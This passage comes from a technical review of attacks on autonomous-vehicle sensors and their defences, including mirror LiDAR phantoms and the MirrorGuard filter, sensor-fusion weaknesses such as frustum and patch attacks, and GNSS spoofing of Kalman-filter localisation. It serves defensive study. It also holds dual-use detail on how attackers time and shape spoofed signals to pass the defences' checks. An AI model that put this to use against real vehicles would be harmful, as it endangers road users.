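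In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the core tests of three of these defences and ran them on 191 phantoms from recordings of the mirror attack. ADoPT's test flagged none of them. CARLO's flagged none when the team drew a tight box round the phantom and two when they used a car-sized box. At one setting, Shadow-Catcher's test flagged 68% of the phantoms but also every comparable real vehicle in simulation, so it would not work as an alarm at that setting.

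These defences were not designed to handle mirrors, and the rebuilt versions were approximate, partly because one of Shadow-Catcher's settings was unpublished. More accurate copies of CARLO and ADoPT would probably still fail, because the reflection of a solid car looks solid and the mirror blocks the view of whatever is behind it.

### How MirrorGuard removes the phantom

The defence that Bouferroum and colleagues propose in place of these checks, also called MirrorGuard, tries to find the mirror first. Every phantom point must lie in a direction that passes through the mirror's surface. The mirror is also opaque, so the LiDAR cannot have seen anything behind it directly. If p is the position of a point relative to the LiDAR, m is the centre of the mirror and n is the direction at right angles to its surface, the beam meets the mirror's plane at λp, where

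λ = (m·n)/(p·n)

If λ is between 0 and 1, the plane lies between the sensor and the point. If λp also falls within the mirror's edges, the point must be a reflection.

Brightness also helps identify phantoms. Light reflects off the mirror on the way out and again on the way back, so a mirror that reflects a share ρ of the light leaves about ρ² of the original strength. In the real recordings, phantoms were only 0.14 to 0.17 times as bright as other surfaces at the same distance. A test that flagged dark points scored 0.875 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. A test that flagged bright points, in line with Yahia and colleagues' suggestion that a "too perfect" return would reveal a mirror, scored 0.132.

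The software works through each scan in this order:

1. It removes the ground, groups the remaining points into clusters and picks out flat, upright surfaces that are unusually bright. These are the suspected mirrors.
2. It looks for clusters that appear behind a suspected mirror, with at least half of their points seen through it.
3. It follows each of these clusters, normally for at least four scans, and checks its height, its darkness and whether the mirror should have blocked the view of it.
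4. Once it confirms a phantom, it deletes those points and matching neighbours. It continues through short gaps in detection, and puts back points that turn out to lie outside the mirror's outline.

All this happens before any detector or tracker receives the data, so the rest of the driving software needs no changes. However, MirrorGuard delays points in suspicious directions while it gathers evidence. In simulation, these points reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. A car at 30 km/h travels 6.1 metres in 0.73 seconds.

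On the real recordings, the delay affected about 5% of each scan. Structures other than the mirrors also passed the brightness test, so some of the delayed points could belong to a pedestrian in line with a shiny panel. Releasing the points after a single scan would lower the share of phantom points removed only slightly, from 96.3% to 94.9%, and a manufacturer might well prefer that.

MirrorGuard assumes a flat, motionless mirror and a single reflection. The mirror has to be brighter than its surroundings and large enough to look flat, and the phantom has to stay fairly close behind it and in view for several scans. The LiDAR must also report calibrated brightness. MirrorGuard does not address objects hidden by a mirror, so it covers only half of the attack that Yahia and colleagues demonstrated.

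### Results on the recorded attack

Bouferroum and colleagues tested MirrorGuard on nine recordings of the original attack, in which they had labelled 21,837 phantom points by hand. It removed 96.3% of these points, and 98.3% of the points it removed were phantoms. It wrongly removed 483 of the 22.9 million other points.

They then replayed the recordings through Autoware. In the three recordings with the largest mirror, Autoware tracked the phantom in the car's path in 41 of 85 scans without the defence and in 1 with it. The recordings had no map or planned route, so the team counted the tracked phantom as in the car's path when it overlapped the area the car was driving into, plus the planner's safety margin.

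In the 216 scans that contained a phantom, the neural detectors rarely classified it as a car. CenterPoint did so in 13 scans and PointPillars in 4. The phantom stayed on the tracker's list mainly because of Autoware's simpler clustering routine, which does not need to recognise an object to detect it.

The team ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Autoware stopped in all 20 attacked drives without MirrorGuard and in none of the 20 with it. In five more attacked drives, the team added a following car, which hit the first car every time. With MirrorGuard there were no collisions. Every stop in the original 20 drives lasted less than two seconds, so a brief false detection can cause a crash.

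The filter did little damage to genuine data. With it on, CenterPoint still found 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had detected in the recordings without it. On two public recordings of city driving with no attack, MirrorGuard deleted none of the 64,006 points from objects in the car's path, though it deleted some points from dark objects elsewhere.

MirrorGuard took 59 milliseconds per scan on average, using eight threads of a server processor and no graphics card. A new scan arrives every 100 milliseconds, and about 1% of scans took longer than that to process. With a single thread and without the step that holds points back, 28% exceeded 100 milliseconds. In a car that needs its processor for other work, MirrorGuard may not always finish one scan before the next arrives.

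### Three kinds of transfer

A defence may have to work against a new attack, with a different sensor, or on the road rather than in simulation. Success in one of these cases is weak evidence of success in the other two.

The best evidence for MirrorGuard comes from its move from simulation to a real sensor. Two thresholds control when it confirms a phantom, and the software normally sets them from the first 60 scans of one drive with each sensor. This gave a darkness threshold of 0.109 in simulation and 0.049 on the real sensor. When the team applied both simulator thresholds unchanged to the real recordings, MirrorGuard again removed 96.31% of the phantom points with 98.30% precision.

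This worked because the real phantoms had a darkness value of 0.01, far below both thresholds. However, the simulator was not fully independent of the recordings, because the team had used them to set the brightness of its phantoms and mirrors. The team had also fitted the limits of one of MirrorGuard's alarms to the published attack.

Even so, the results contrast sharply with those for machine learning. The team trained five neural and statistical detectors in the same simulator, and each found at least 96.6% of the phantom points on new simulated drives. On the real recordings, less than 3% of the points they removed were phantom. But the test on real data only replayed recordings, and MirrorGuard has not yet affected how a real car drives.

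There is much less evidence on other sensors. MirrorGuard's real recordings all came from one model, the Ouster OS1-128. In simulation, MirrorGuard still removed at least 97% of the phantom points when the team reduced the sensor's 128 channels to 64 or 32. This tests a coarser scan, but not another manufacturer's noise or brightness calibration, which the darkness test depends on. CARLO has a similar gap, because Sun and colleagues set its thresholds on part of the KITTI data set and tested it on other parts.

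The team also tested other attacks by varying the mirror's size and angle and by having it reflect a parked car. MirrorGuard missed the phantom in two of ten simulated drives at 35 km/h because the phantom was visible for only three scans. Learned detectors did poorly even with a new mirror angle. LMNet, for example, found 98% of the phantom points when its training included the same angle, but only 50% when the angle was outside the range it had trained on.

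The table shows the tests that Sun and colleagues and Bouferroum and colleagues report. Neither team tested 3D-TC2.

| Defence | Another attack | Another sensor | Simulation to road |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Stopped most injections of up to 200 points; missed mirror phantoms | Tested only together with the mirror attack | Simulated attacks added to real street scans |
| Shadow-Catcher | Could not separate mirror phantoms from real cars | Tested only together with the mirror attack | Real phantoms compared with simulated cars |
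| ADoPT | Missed mirror phantoms | Tested only together with the mirror attack | Real recordings |
| MirrorGuard | Worked on most variations of the mirror attack; hidden objects not tested | Simulated sensors with fewer channels | Worked on real recordings; not tested in a moving car |

For the three older defences, the mirror test changed both the attack and the sensor, so either could have caused a failure. The setting may partly explain Shadow-Catcher's failure, because the region behind real vehicles was not empty in the simulated scans.

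MirrorGuard is also untested in rain, in fog, at night, and on streets with many glass fronts or wet surfaces. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues write in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* that research has largely overlooked how weather affects both attacks and defences.

### Why a fixed attack is a weak test

Suppose D(a) is the share of phantom points that a defence removes under attack a. A test against one existing attack a₀ measures D(a₀). An adaptive attacker can choose from the whole set A of attacks that are feasible, and will pick the one the defence handles worst:

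min D(a) over all a in A ≤ D(a₀)

The gap may be small or nearly as large as D(a₀), and the fixed test does not show which. The set A also grows as attackers' equipment improves, as it did when the number of false points they could create rose from 200 to 1,000.

Sun and colleagues tested CARLO against an attacker who knew how it worked and tried to shrink the box around the false car, which would reduce the free space inside. The attempt failed, but the simulated attacker could only move or rotate the whole pattern of points, which the team acknowledge hardly changes the size of the box. The equipment they describe lets an attacker adjust the position of each point, so the test covered only part of what was already possible in 2020.

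Attackers may not need to know which detector a car uses. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) found in digital tests that a map of the regions one detector relies on to recognise a car also helped to hide cars from another detector.

Bouferroum and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows every setting in MirrorGuard. They first made the phantom about twice as bright to weaken the darkness test. The share of points removed fell to 89% on the real recordings and 82% in simulation, but the simulated car still did not stop in any of ten drives. They increased the brightness by editing the data, and a real attacker might find the same increase hard to achieve. In one recording, even a white car reflected in the mirror was only 0.135 times as bright as its background.

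They also placed a real object beside the phantom to test whether the defence would delete the real object by mistake. At worst, MirrorGuard removed 7.2% of a pedestrian's LiDAR points and 1.2% of a car's.

These results are encouraging, but MirrorGuard's designers chose both strategies themselves. A harder test would have a program search for the mirror arrangements that the defence handles worst, including ones that break its assumptions. The team's simulator already records where every point came from, so it could score arrangements of flat mirrors, but curved or moving mirrors would need a new model.

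## Camera fused with LiDAR or radar when one sensor is attacked

The defences in the last two sections protect a LiDAR with its own hardware or data. Most automated vehicles also have cameras and radar, and an attacker who deceives the LiDAR usually does not attack these. Sensor fusion therefore helps against simple attacks, but it tends to fail when the attacked sensor has too much weight in the combined estimate, or when the false data agrees with what the other sensors detect.

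### Early, mid-level and late fusion

Early fusion merges the sensors' raw data, mid-level fusion merges their features, and late fusion merges their detections. Some early-fusion systems project each LiDAR point into the camera image and attach the image features at that pixel to the point.

Researchers use the terms "early fusion" and "late fusion" loosely. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes one model as late fusion, although it joins features and never produces separate camera and radar detections. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses "early fusion" for designs that others would call mid-level. For security, the label matters less than whether the software can compare separate results from each sensor at any point.

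Some systems work in a cascade instead. One network finds a car in the camera image, and a second network then searches only the LiDAR points in that direction. If the first network misses the car, the second does not search for it.

### Choosing a sensor's weight

Suppose a late-fusion system has to decide whether a pedestrian is on the road ahead, starting from a prior probability of 0.5. The camera gives a probability of 0.9, but the LiDAR gives 0.02 because an attacker has removed most of the pedestrian's LiDAR points.

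A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), which makes the camera's odds 9 and the LiDAR's about 0.0204. If the two sensors make errors independently, the software can multiply the odds:

9 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.18, which is a probability of about 0.16

The pedestrian now looks unlikely because the LiDAR's estimate is more extreme than the camera's. The calculation is valid only if the LiDAR's 0.02 is well calibrated, and a detector trained on clean data hasn't learned to account for attacks.

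A designer can reduce the LiDAR's influence by raising its odds to a power w between 0 and 1:

combined odds = (camera odds) × (LiDAR odds)^w

With w = 0.2, the LiDAR's factor becomes about 0.46, the combined odds are about 4.1 and the probability of a pedestrian is about 0.8. That probability stays above 0.5 for any w below roughly 0.56.

But if the attacker hides the pedestrian from the camera instead, the two readings swap. The camera gives 0.02 and the LiDAR 0.9, and with w = 0.2 the result is about 0.03, which is worse than the 0.16 from equal weights. A fixed weight that protects against attacks on one sensor makes the car more vulnerable to attacks on the other, and designers have to choose it before they know which sensor will be attacked. If the car adjusts the weight while driving, an attacker may be able to influence the adjustment.

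A network that merges features has no explicit w. Training sets each sensor's influence according to what improves results on ordinary data, and the only way to measure that influence is to disturb the sensor.

### Five camera-radar models under attack

Zhou and colleagues did this with five published models that combine a camera with radar and have public code. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to everything in the image. The team ran the models on recorded drives from nuScenes and disturbed one sensor's data at a time.

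The eight camera disturbances were three kinds of ordinary blur (such as dirt on the lens might cause), four kinds of motion blur, and a distortion that imitates an extra lens in front of the camera. Earlier research had shown that sound can cause motion blur by shaking a camera's stabiliser. The three radar disturbances gave points a wrong distance, added false points or removed real ones. Each disturbance came in three strengths.

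The table shows each model's worst result as a change from its result on clean data, measured in mean average precision for the detection models and mean error in distance for the depth models.

| Model | Measure | Worst camera disturbance | Worst radar disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Precision | −26% | −4% |
| CRN | Precision | −25% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | Depth error | +243% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | +430% | +13% |
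| DORN | Depth error | +353% | +17% |

The clean results differ between the camera and radar tests for four of the five models. For example, CRN's clean precision is 47.3 out of 100 in one and 57.5 in the other, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain why. They also list two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the set with the smaller clean error. The columns are therefore only roughly comparable, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap between them.

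Even mild disturbances seriously degraded performance. The weakest vertical motion blur cut RADIANT's precision from 36.3 to 29.0 and CRN's from 47.3 to 40.7. Zhou and colleagues write that this blur raised depth error by 251%, but that figure applies only to Cam&mmWave. Depth error roughly doubled for DORN and rose by 48% for RC-PDA.

Increasing the blur soon stopped lowering the detectors' scores. At full strength, most of the camera disturbances left RADIANT at about 27 and CRN at about 35, even though they distort the image in very different ways. One possible reason is that the team altered only the front camera's images, while a nuScenes car has six cameras. If the scores cover all six views, the five unaltered ones would raise the average, and the loss in the front view would be greater than 25%.

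Corrupting the radar data barely changed the results. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's precision from 57.5 to 55.9 and raised the depth models' errors by 2% to 4%. Adding 10% false points slightly improved both detectors, so differences of a point or less are probably not meaningful. The largest losses came from distance errors of 200%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models use each sensor. An image covers the scene densely, while the radar in nuScenes returns few points. The detectors usually propose objects from the image first and keep only radar points that match a proposal, so most false points never reach the final stage. The models also give little weight to radar points that seem unreliable. Depth models use radar distances more directly, which would explain why false distances hurt them more.

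This makes the detectors' robustness against radar attacks less reassuring. If losing 70% of the radar points hardly affects detection, radar was contributing little and cannot make up for a blurred camera. The filtering that removes false radar points also removes real ones that the camera fails to confirm.

The study is limited as evidence about attacks. The team edited recorded data and did not test how the disturbances would affect control of a vehicle. Blur and missing radar points have no common scale of severity, so the comparison depends partly on the strengths the team chose. The disturbances were also crude, since the team did not tailor any of them to a particular model or design the false radar points to imitate a particular vehicle. A capable attacker might do more damage through either sensor. Newer radars that return more points may have more influence in fusion, which could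 help or harm the result. The team tested no early-fusion model because they found none with public code.

### What fusion stops

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is better known for defeating fusion, but it also provides the best evidence in its favour. It first repeated the injection attack of Sun and colleagues, which had succeeded about 80% of the time against LiDAR-only detectors. Against three of four camera-LiDAR models with no added defence, the attack generally created a false vehicle in less than 5% of cases. The camera showed an empty road where the injected points were, and the models discarded them. The exception, EPNET, was already unreliable, with nearly 40% of its detections false without any attack.

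The survey by Zhang and colleagues supports this view. An object that an attacker erases from the LiDAR data may still be visible to the camera, and according to the survey, several patch attacks that create, hide or shift objects lead to braking or a collision only in a car that relies on cameras alone. Fusion can therefore change an attack's outcome, but researchers have tried only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on detection or localisation against it. Some of the other 55 would probably fail, so a list of successful attacks on single sensors overstates the danger to a car with several. But nobody knows which ones would fail, so a manufacturer cannot assume that fusion will stop an untested attack.

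### The frustum attack

Hallyburton and colleagues then designed an attack that deceives only the LiDAR but keeps its data consistent with the camera's. It exploits the fact that a single camera does not measure distance. A camera maps a point at position (x, y, z), where z is the distance ahead, to the image position (fx/z, fy/z), where f depends on the lens. If all three coordinates grow by a factor k, the image position stays the same:

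(f·kx/kz, f·ky/kz) = (fx/z, fy/z)

The region of space that appears inside a real car's box in the camera image is a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off, which widens with distance from the camera. False LiDAR points anywhere in this region line up with the car in the image. A fusion rule that checks for overlap in the image will accept them and may place the car nearer or farther away than it is.

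In one example, a real car 25 metres away had 238 LiDAR points. The team added 20 false ones in a loose cluster 7 metres behind it, and the fusion model reported the car at the false position. This model allows only one 3D object for each car in the image, so the false object replaced the real one.

The team tested three LiDAR-only and four fusion models on more than 75 million simulated variations of KITTI street scenes. For each real car, they varied the number of false points and their distance, and called the car "attackable" if any combination produced a false detection near the false points. Between 15 and 40 metres, nearly every car was attackable on all seven models. At 35 metres, about half the cars could also be hidden from every model except EPNET.

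These percentages show how widespread the weakness is, not how often an attack on the road would succeed, because a real attacker cannot try every combination on the same scene and keep the best one. But the attack does not need much precision. A random cluster of points worked about as well as the outline of a car, and a few tens of points were enough on average. The team also attacked Baidu's Apollo software over many frames in a simulator and deceived its tracking and control.

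The physical evidence is more limited. Using an older Velodyne VLP-16, the team moved false points steadily back and forth behind a real car, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the attacker and the target car moving. The VLP-16 also lacks random timing, which would scatter the false points along the line of sight. The points would stay inside the frustum but might no longer look like one object.

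Fusion restricts the attacker even when a frustum attack succeeds, because the false LiDAR points must line up with a real object in the camera's view. The attacker can no longer make a phantom appear on an empty road. A second distance measurement, from radar or a pair of cameras, could reveal that the LiDAR distance is wrong if the fusion software gives the second measurement enough weight.

### Patches that the LiDAR does not correct

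Cheng and colleagues attacked camera-LiDAR fusion through the camera alone, using an adversarial patch. The camera is the less important sensor in these models because LiDAR measures 3D positions directly, which might limit the patch's effect. The team tested six models on nuScenes, all of which merge data or features.

They first mapped where each model was sensitive. A program altered the whole image to lower the scores of all detected objects, while a penalty kept the changes to a minimum. The changes that remained marked the sensitive areas. In four models, these areas lay mainly on the objects themselves. In the other two, both named BEVFusion but developed separately, they covered the entire scene, including empty road.

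A patch on the road then had the effects the maps predicted. It cut mean average precision from 82.4 to 35.3 on one BEVFusion model and from 88.6 to 55.3 on the other. For pedestrians, the first model's precision fell from 99.0 to 24.2. The other four models' scores hardly changed. Both BEVFusion models overlay camera and LiDAR features on a shared map of the ground before merging them. This may be how the damage spreads, but two models are too few to be sure.

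A patch on the object itself worked against all six. The target's average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while nearby objects kept their scores. For comparison, Autoware's default detector drops anything below 0.35. The LiDAR data still contained the whole object but helped only a little. On a camera-only model, the same kind of attack reduced the score from 0.955 to 0.095.

These are white-box results, because computing the patch requires the target model's internal calculations. The road patch was also made for one scene, with the victim's car standing still. For a physical test, the team photographed pedestrians with and without a printed patch and used the photographs to replace the front camera's images in 30 nuScenes frames, keeping the original LiDAR data. The patch lowered the pedestrians' scores from 0.672 to 0.217. A printed patch can therefore still work when photographed,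 but no car drove past it, and a tracker might have kept track of the pedestrians through some of the frames in which the model missed them.

Late fusion might well do better here, since a separate LiDAR detector would still report the object. The software would then have to resolve the same conflict as in the worked example, where the LiDAR detects a pedestrian and the camera does not.

### Deceiving both sensors at once

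*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used a single physical object to challenge the usual argument for fusion, which assumes that an attacker cannot deceive every sensor at the same time. An object's shape affects both how it reflects laser pulses and how it looks in an image, so a program can search for a shape that makes both detectors fail. The team 3D-printed such an object and recorded it with real sensors, and found that the attack carried over to other fusion algorithms. The attacker does not have to synchronise any equipment, because the object's presence is enough to deceive both sensors. However, as Hallyburton and colleagues point out, the attacker needs the target's perception model or a close copy of it to design such an object.

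In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (April 2026) simulated a coordinated injection attack. They pasted a car or pedestrian into the camera image and added matching LiDAR points at the same place, 20 to 40 metres ahead. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported the right class with a score above 0.5 in a box that overlapped the intended position. The attack succeeded in 342 of 400 KITTI scenes (85.5%), including 176 of 200 with false cars and 166 of 200 with false pedestrians.

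Khan and Hasan's experiment does not establish their conclusion that agreement between sensors can defeat fusion, though the conclusion is plausible. Their detector, PointPillars, normally uses LiDAR alone. They describe a pipeline that attaches image features to the LiDAR points before detection, but they report no test with the false points and an unaltered image. The false points came from a library of real objects in other scenes, so a LiDAR detector would probably have accepted many of them without help from the camera. Running the same 400 scenes without the image patch would show how much coordinating the two attacks adds.

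The simulation also assumes that both false signals arrive perfectly aligned. On the road, an attacker would have to keep them aligned in position and time while the car moves, a problem Khan and Hasan leave for future work. The printed object is currently better evidence that one attacker can deceive two sensors, because the phantom's effect on fusion is a hypothesis that still has to be tested with a control experiment.

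### Estimating reliability while driving

If no fixed weight suits every attack, the car could estimate each sensor's reliability as it drives. Zhou and colleagues outline such a design but have not built or tested it. It starts with each sensor's own uncertainty. That is not enough, because an attacked sensor can be wrong and confident, so the design also measures disagreement. For a camera distance d₁ and a radar distance d₂ to the same spot, with uncertainties σ₁ and σ₂, one measure is

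e = |d₁ − d₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the camera gives 30 metres with an uncertainty of 2 and the radar 20 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5, e is 4, a strong sign that something is wrong.

A mismatch between the two sensors does not show which one is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from the previous few moments and checking which sensor's data differs from the prediction. The software would then give more weight to the other sensor, and in severe cases rely on it alone. It could do this separately for each part of the scene, so that a smear on one side of the lens does not make it discount the whole image.

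An attacker can exploit each step. False data that drifts slowly can pull the prediction along with it, and the same problem affects the filters cars use to estimate their own position. Delayed data from a healthy sensor also looks like disagreement, because objects have moved in the meantime. An attacker can also blur the camera image just enough that the software treats it as unreliable. The car would then depend on radar, which is poor at telling a person from a post, and might miss a pedestrian even though no false signal reached the radar.

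Two members of the frustum attack's team have built and tested a method of this general kind, though for a different setting. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, estimate trust in whole vehicles and roadside sensor units that share their detections at a junction. Their software keeps two running totals for each of these participants, α for evidence in its favour and β for evidence against it. Trust is the average

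α / (α + β)

Each tracked object has its own trust, calculated in the same way. The software uses each participant's LiDAR scan to work out which areas that participant can see, so that no participant loses trust for missing a car behind a wall. If a participant reports an object, the object's α increases in proportion to that participant's trust. If a participant should see the object but does not report it, the object's β increases. Participants gain or lose trust according to whether their reports match the objects with high trust. The designer can give evidence against a participant more weight than evidence in its favour, so that trust falls faster than it builds. A participant with low trust has less influence on the estimated positions.

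The team tested trust-based fusion in the CARLA simulator with four participants, adding attacks to the recorded data. Their error score combined position errors with missing and extra objects. When one participant reported false objects that stayed in place, trust-based fusion removed 94% of the error added by the attack. When two participants reported false objects that wandered at random, it removed 76% on average. When an attacker hid two objects from one participant, the shared picture barely got worse because the others could still see them. The software still quickly identified the attacked participant as untrustworthy.

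Hallyburton and Pajic name three ways to defeat the method: attackers who coordinate, attackers who lie about what they can see, and places with too few participants. To see why coordination matters, suppose three participants, each with a trust of 0.8, should all be able to see a certain spot, and one of them reports a phantom there. If the phantom starts with α = β = 1, one round gives α = 1.8 and β = 2.6, and its trust falls to 0.41. If the attacker controls two of the three and both report the phantom, α and β swap values and its trust rises to 0.59. The honest participant then starts to lose trust, because it disagrees with an object that the software rates as more likely real than not. The two attacked participants in the simulation did not coordinate in this way.

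The small number of sensors is the hardest limit to overcome inside a single car. When a camera and a LiDAR disagree, there is no majority. Radar adds a third sensor, and designs with enough sensors can offer guarantees under stated assumptions, but the sensors must be independent in practice. In a frustum attack, the camera correctly detects a car in the same direction as the spoofed LiDAR points, so a trust estimate based on agreement in the image would not flag the LiDAR.

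Hallyburton and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make a defence against false objects discard real ones. CARLO, the defence from the previous section, rejects a detected car if too many LiDAR points lie behind it. In simulation, the team placed false points behind real cars, and CARLO discarded the cars as fakes. The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time at 50 metres. The trust-based system reduces this risk by flagging a distrusted object and continuing to track it, but the planner must then decide whether to brake for something that may not exist.

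## False satellite positions and the confidence of the localisation filter

Localisation software weighs sensors against each other to work out where the car is, as the fusion software in the previous section does to work out what is on the road. In localisation, the weights already change while the car drives, which usually limits the effect of false satellite signals. This protection weakens during short periods when the software's position estimate is uncertain, and researchers have designed attacks in which the attacker waits for these periods.

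### How a Kalman filter weighs a reading

Baidu's Apollo software estimates a car's position from three sources. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation 200 times a second, LiDAR software matches scans to a stored map five times a second, and a satellite receiver reports a position once a second. Apollo combines them with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the car's position and how uncertain that estimate is. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found Kalman filters in 14 of 18 papers on this kind of localisation at leading robotics conferences.

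The filter first uses the inertial data to predict where the car has moved, which adds some uncertainty. When a satellite or LiDAR position arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it. In one dimension, such as the car's sideways position on the road, the update is

new estimate = x + K(z − x), where K = P/(P + R)

Here x is the predicted position and z is the position the sensor reports. P is the variance of the prediction, the square of its typical error, and R is the variance of the sensor's reading. K, the Kalman gain, is the weight given to the new reading and lies between 0 and 1. After the update, the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − K)P.

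The difference z − x is the innovation. Most filters test it before they use a reading, and reject the reading if

(z − x)²/(P + R) > 3.84

If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one genuine reading in twenty fails this test. Some filters reduce the influence of a failed reading instead of discarding it.

Suppose a false satellite signal puts the car 2.5 metres to the side of its predicted position, and R is 1 square metre. The result depends on P:

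| Variance of the prediction, P | Weight, K | Test value | Response to the false reading | Most that any one accepted reading can move the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 m² (typical error 0.2 m) | 0.04 | 6.0 | Rejected | 0.08 m |
| 1 m² (typical error 1 m) | 0.5 | 3.1 | Accepted; estimate moves 1.25 m | 1.39 m |

The same false signal works only when the filter's confidence is low. When confidence is high, a more cautious attacker still gains little, because the largest false reading that passes the test moves the estimate by only 8 centimetres. LiDAR positions correct most of that shift before the next satellite reading arrives.

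The test can also reject correct readings. In the second case, the update lowers P from 1 to 0.5, so the filter becomes more confident even though its estimate is now 1.25 metres out. If the LiDAR position has a variance of 0.1, the filter will reject a correct LiDAR position once the estimate is more than √(3.84 × 0.6), or about 1.5 metres, from the truth. A second false satellite position could push the error past that distance unless a LiDAR update reduces it first.

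### The attack on Apollo's filter

Shen and colleagues looked for this effect in Apollo's localisation software, which Baidu's own tests had found accurate to about 5 centimetres. They took a four-minute recording of a drive in Sunnyvale, California, and searched each ten-second stretch for the false satellite readings that would do the most damage. In 76% of the stretches, even these readings could not shift the estimate by 0.9 metres, enough to take a car off a typical local road. On a synthetic drive with noise-free sensors, the shift never exceeded 8 centimetres.

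In 14% of the real stretches, however, the error passed 2 metres and grew exponentially. The filter had begun to reject the LiDAR positions as outliers, so the false satellite positions dominated its estimate. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It was strongly associated with high uncertainty in the filter's estimate and in the LiDAR's map matching. Both come from ordinary noise and inaccuracy, so the attacker does not have to cause them.

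An attacker cannot read P from outside the car, but can watch how the car moves. In the team's FusionRipper attack, a following vehicle first shifts the car's satellite position sideways by a small, constant amount. If the car starts to drift in its lane, the filter is probably accepting the false readings, and the attacker increases the shift. The car steers to correct an error that does not exist, so it moves in the opposite direction to the shift.

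The team tried the attack from every possible starting moment in six recordings, one from Apollo and five from the public KAIST Complex Urban data set. An attack succeeded if, within two minutes, the position error grew large enough to take the car off the road or, in a second test, into the oncoming lane. On every recording, the success rate was at least 97% for leaving the road and at least 91% for entering the oncoming lane. The average attack took less than 30 seconds.

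For those rates, the team tried every combination of attack settings on each recording and kept the best one. When they chose the settings on four recordings and tested them on a fifth, the rates were 84% and 81%. These are fairer estimates of what an attacker could expect, since an attacker can't test settings on a drive in advance.

On the other hand, the team made some of the tests harder for the attack than necessary. The public data set has no LiDAR map, so they gave the filter the car's true position as its LiDAR reading, with a typical uncertainty. They also picked the local drives on which the filter was most confident. In a closed-loop simulation with the full Apollo software, the attack steered the car into a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another.

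Shen and colleagues never transmitted a false signal to a car on a road, because of the cost and legal restrictions. They assumed that the attacker can set the receiver's position to any value while signal quality looks normal, and can track the car precisely from behind. Apollo's filter was the only production-grade one they could obtain, so it is unknown whether other cars, such as Waymo's, are vulnerable. In *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation*, Liu and Wang (2025) later designed another attack that passes the innovation test and takes a car off the road.

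### Whether a real signal would be accurate enough

According to the survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, environmental noise and incomplete knowledge of the receiver often limit satellite spoofing in practice to an accuracy of metres, and fusion with other sensors reduces its effect further. The main bottleneck in the survey's assessment is continuity, since the attacker has to maintain the false position while the error grows.

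Shen and colleagues tested their attack with slightly imperfect signals. Random position errors of about 6 centimetres hardly changed the success rates, and errors of about 17 centimetres lowered them to 84% and 74% on the Apollo recording. The researchers did not test errors of a metre. Completely random false positions, up to 10 metres from the true position, took the car off the road in only 3.7% of attempts.

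In the worked example, an error of up to one metre would turn the intended 2.5-metre shift into one between 1.5 and 3.5 metres. With P = 1, the filter would accept the 1.5-metre shift and move its estimate by 0.75 metres, but reject the 3.5-metre shift. Poor accuracy therefore slows the attack because the filter rejects some of the false readings, but those it accepts can still move the estimate.

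In *The Ghost Navigator*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) repeated the FusionRipper attack on Apollo's software with larger position errors and a delay for human reaction time. FusionRipper's success rate fell to 59.5% for sending the car off the road and 45.5% for sending it into the oncoming lane. Their own attack, which starts when the car accelerates or cruises at speed, reached 82% and 73.5% under similar conditions. In their noise-free simulations, the filter gave the satellite position more weight as the car accelerated harder. An attacker can see acceleration from the roadside, so the moments when the filter is vulnerable may be easier to predict than Shen and colleagues thought.

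They also drove a test vehicle into a kerb at no more than 4 metres per second. They inserted the false positions in software, so the test shows how the vehicle responds to a false position but not how accurate a radio attack would be.

The accuracy an attacker needs also depends on the filter. Shen and colleagues tested two Kalman filters designed for general robotics, whose normal errors exceeded a metre. Random false positions took the car off the road in 97% and 96% of attempts. The objection is a good reason to doubt that an attacker on a real road would succeed 97% of the time against a well-tuned filter, but it is a weak basis for a safety case because it holds only if attackers' equipment does not improve.

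### Defences at the receiver

A second satellite receiver can make a car harder to deceive. If two antennas are a metre apart on the roof, the positions calculated from their signals should be a metre apart, in a direction that matches the car's heading. A single false transmission tends to give both receivers the same position. To pass the check, the attacker has to deliver a different, coordinated signal to each antenna of a moving car. Zhang, Luo and colleagues agree that comparing receivers makes an attack harder. But the check works poorly if each receiver's normal error is larger than the gap between the antennas.

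Another check needs only one antenna. A receiver can detect movements of less than a centimetre by measuring the phase of a satellite's radio wave. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) compares these movements with those that a low-cost inertial unit predicts. If a false signal does not reproduce the car's small bumps and sways, the two will not match. On recordings from a car in Austin, Texas, which included streets between tall buildings, the check detected worst-case attacks within two seconds, much less time than FusionRipper usually needs to succeed. However, the researchers added the attacks to the recordings afterwards, and the method needs a well-calibrated, high-precision receiver.

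Shen and colleagues also suggest reducing the uncertainty that makes the take-over possible, but think this would require a breakthrough in sensors or LiDAR map matching. In the nearer term, they propose checking the filter against something it does not already use, such as lane markings.

### Lane markings as an independent check

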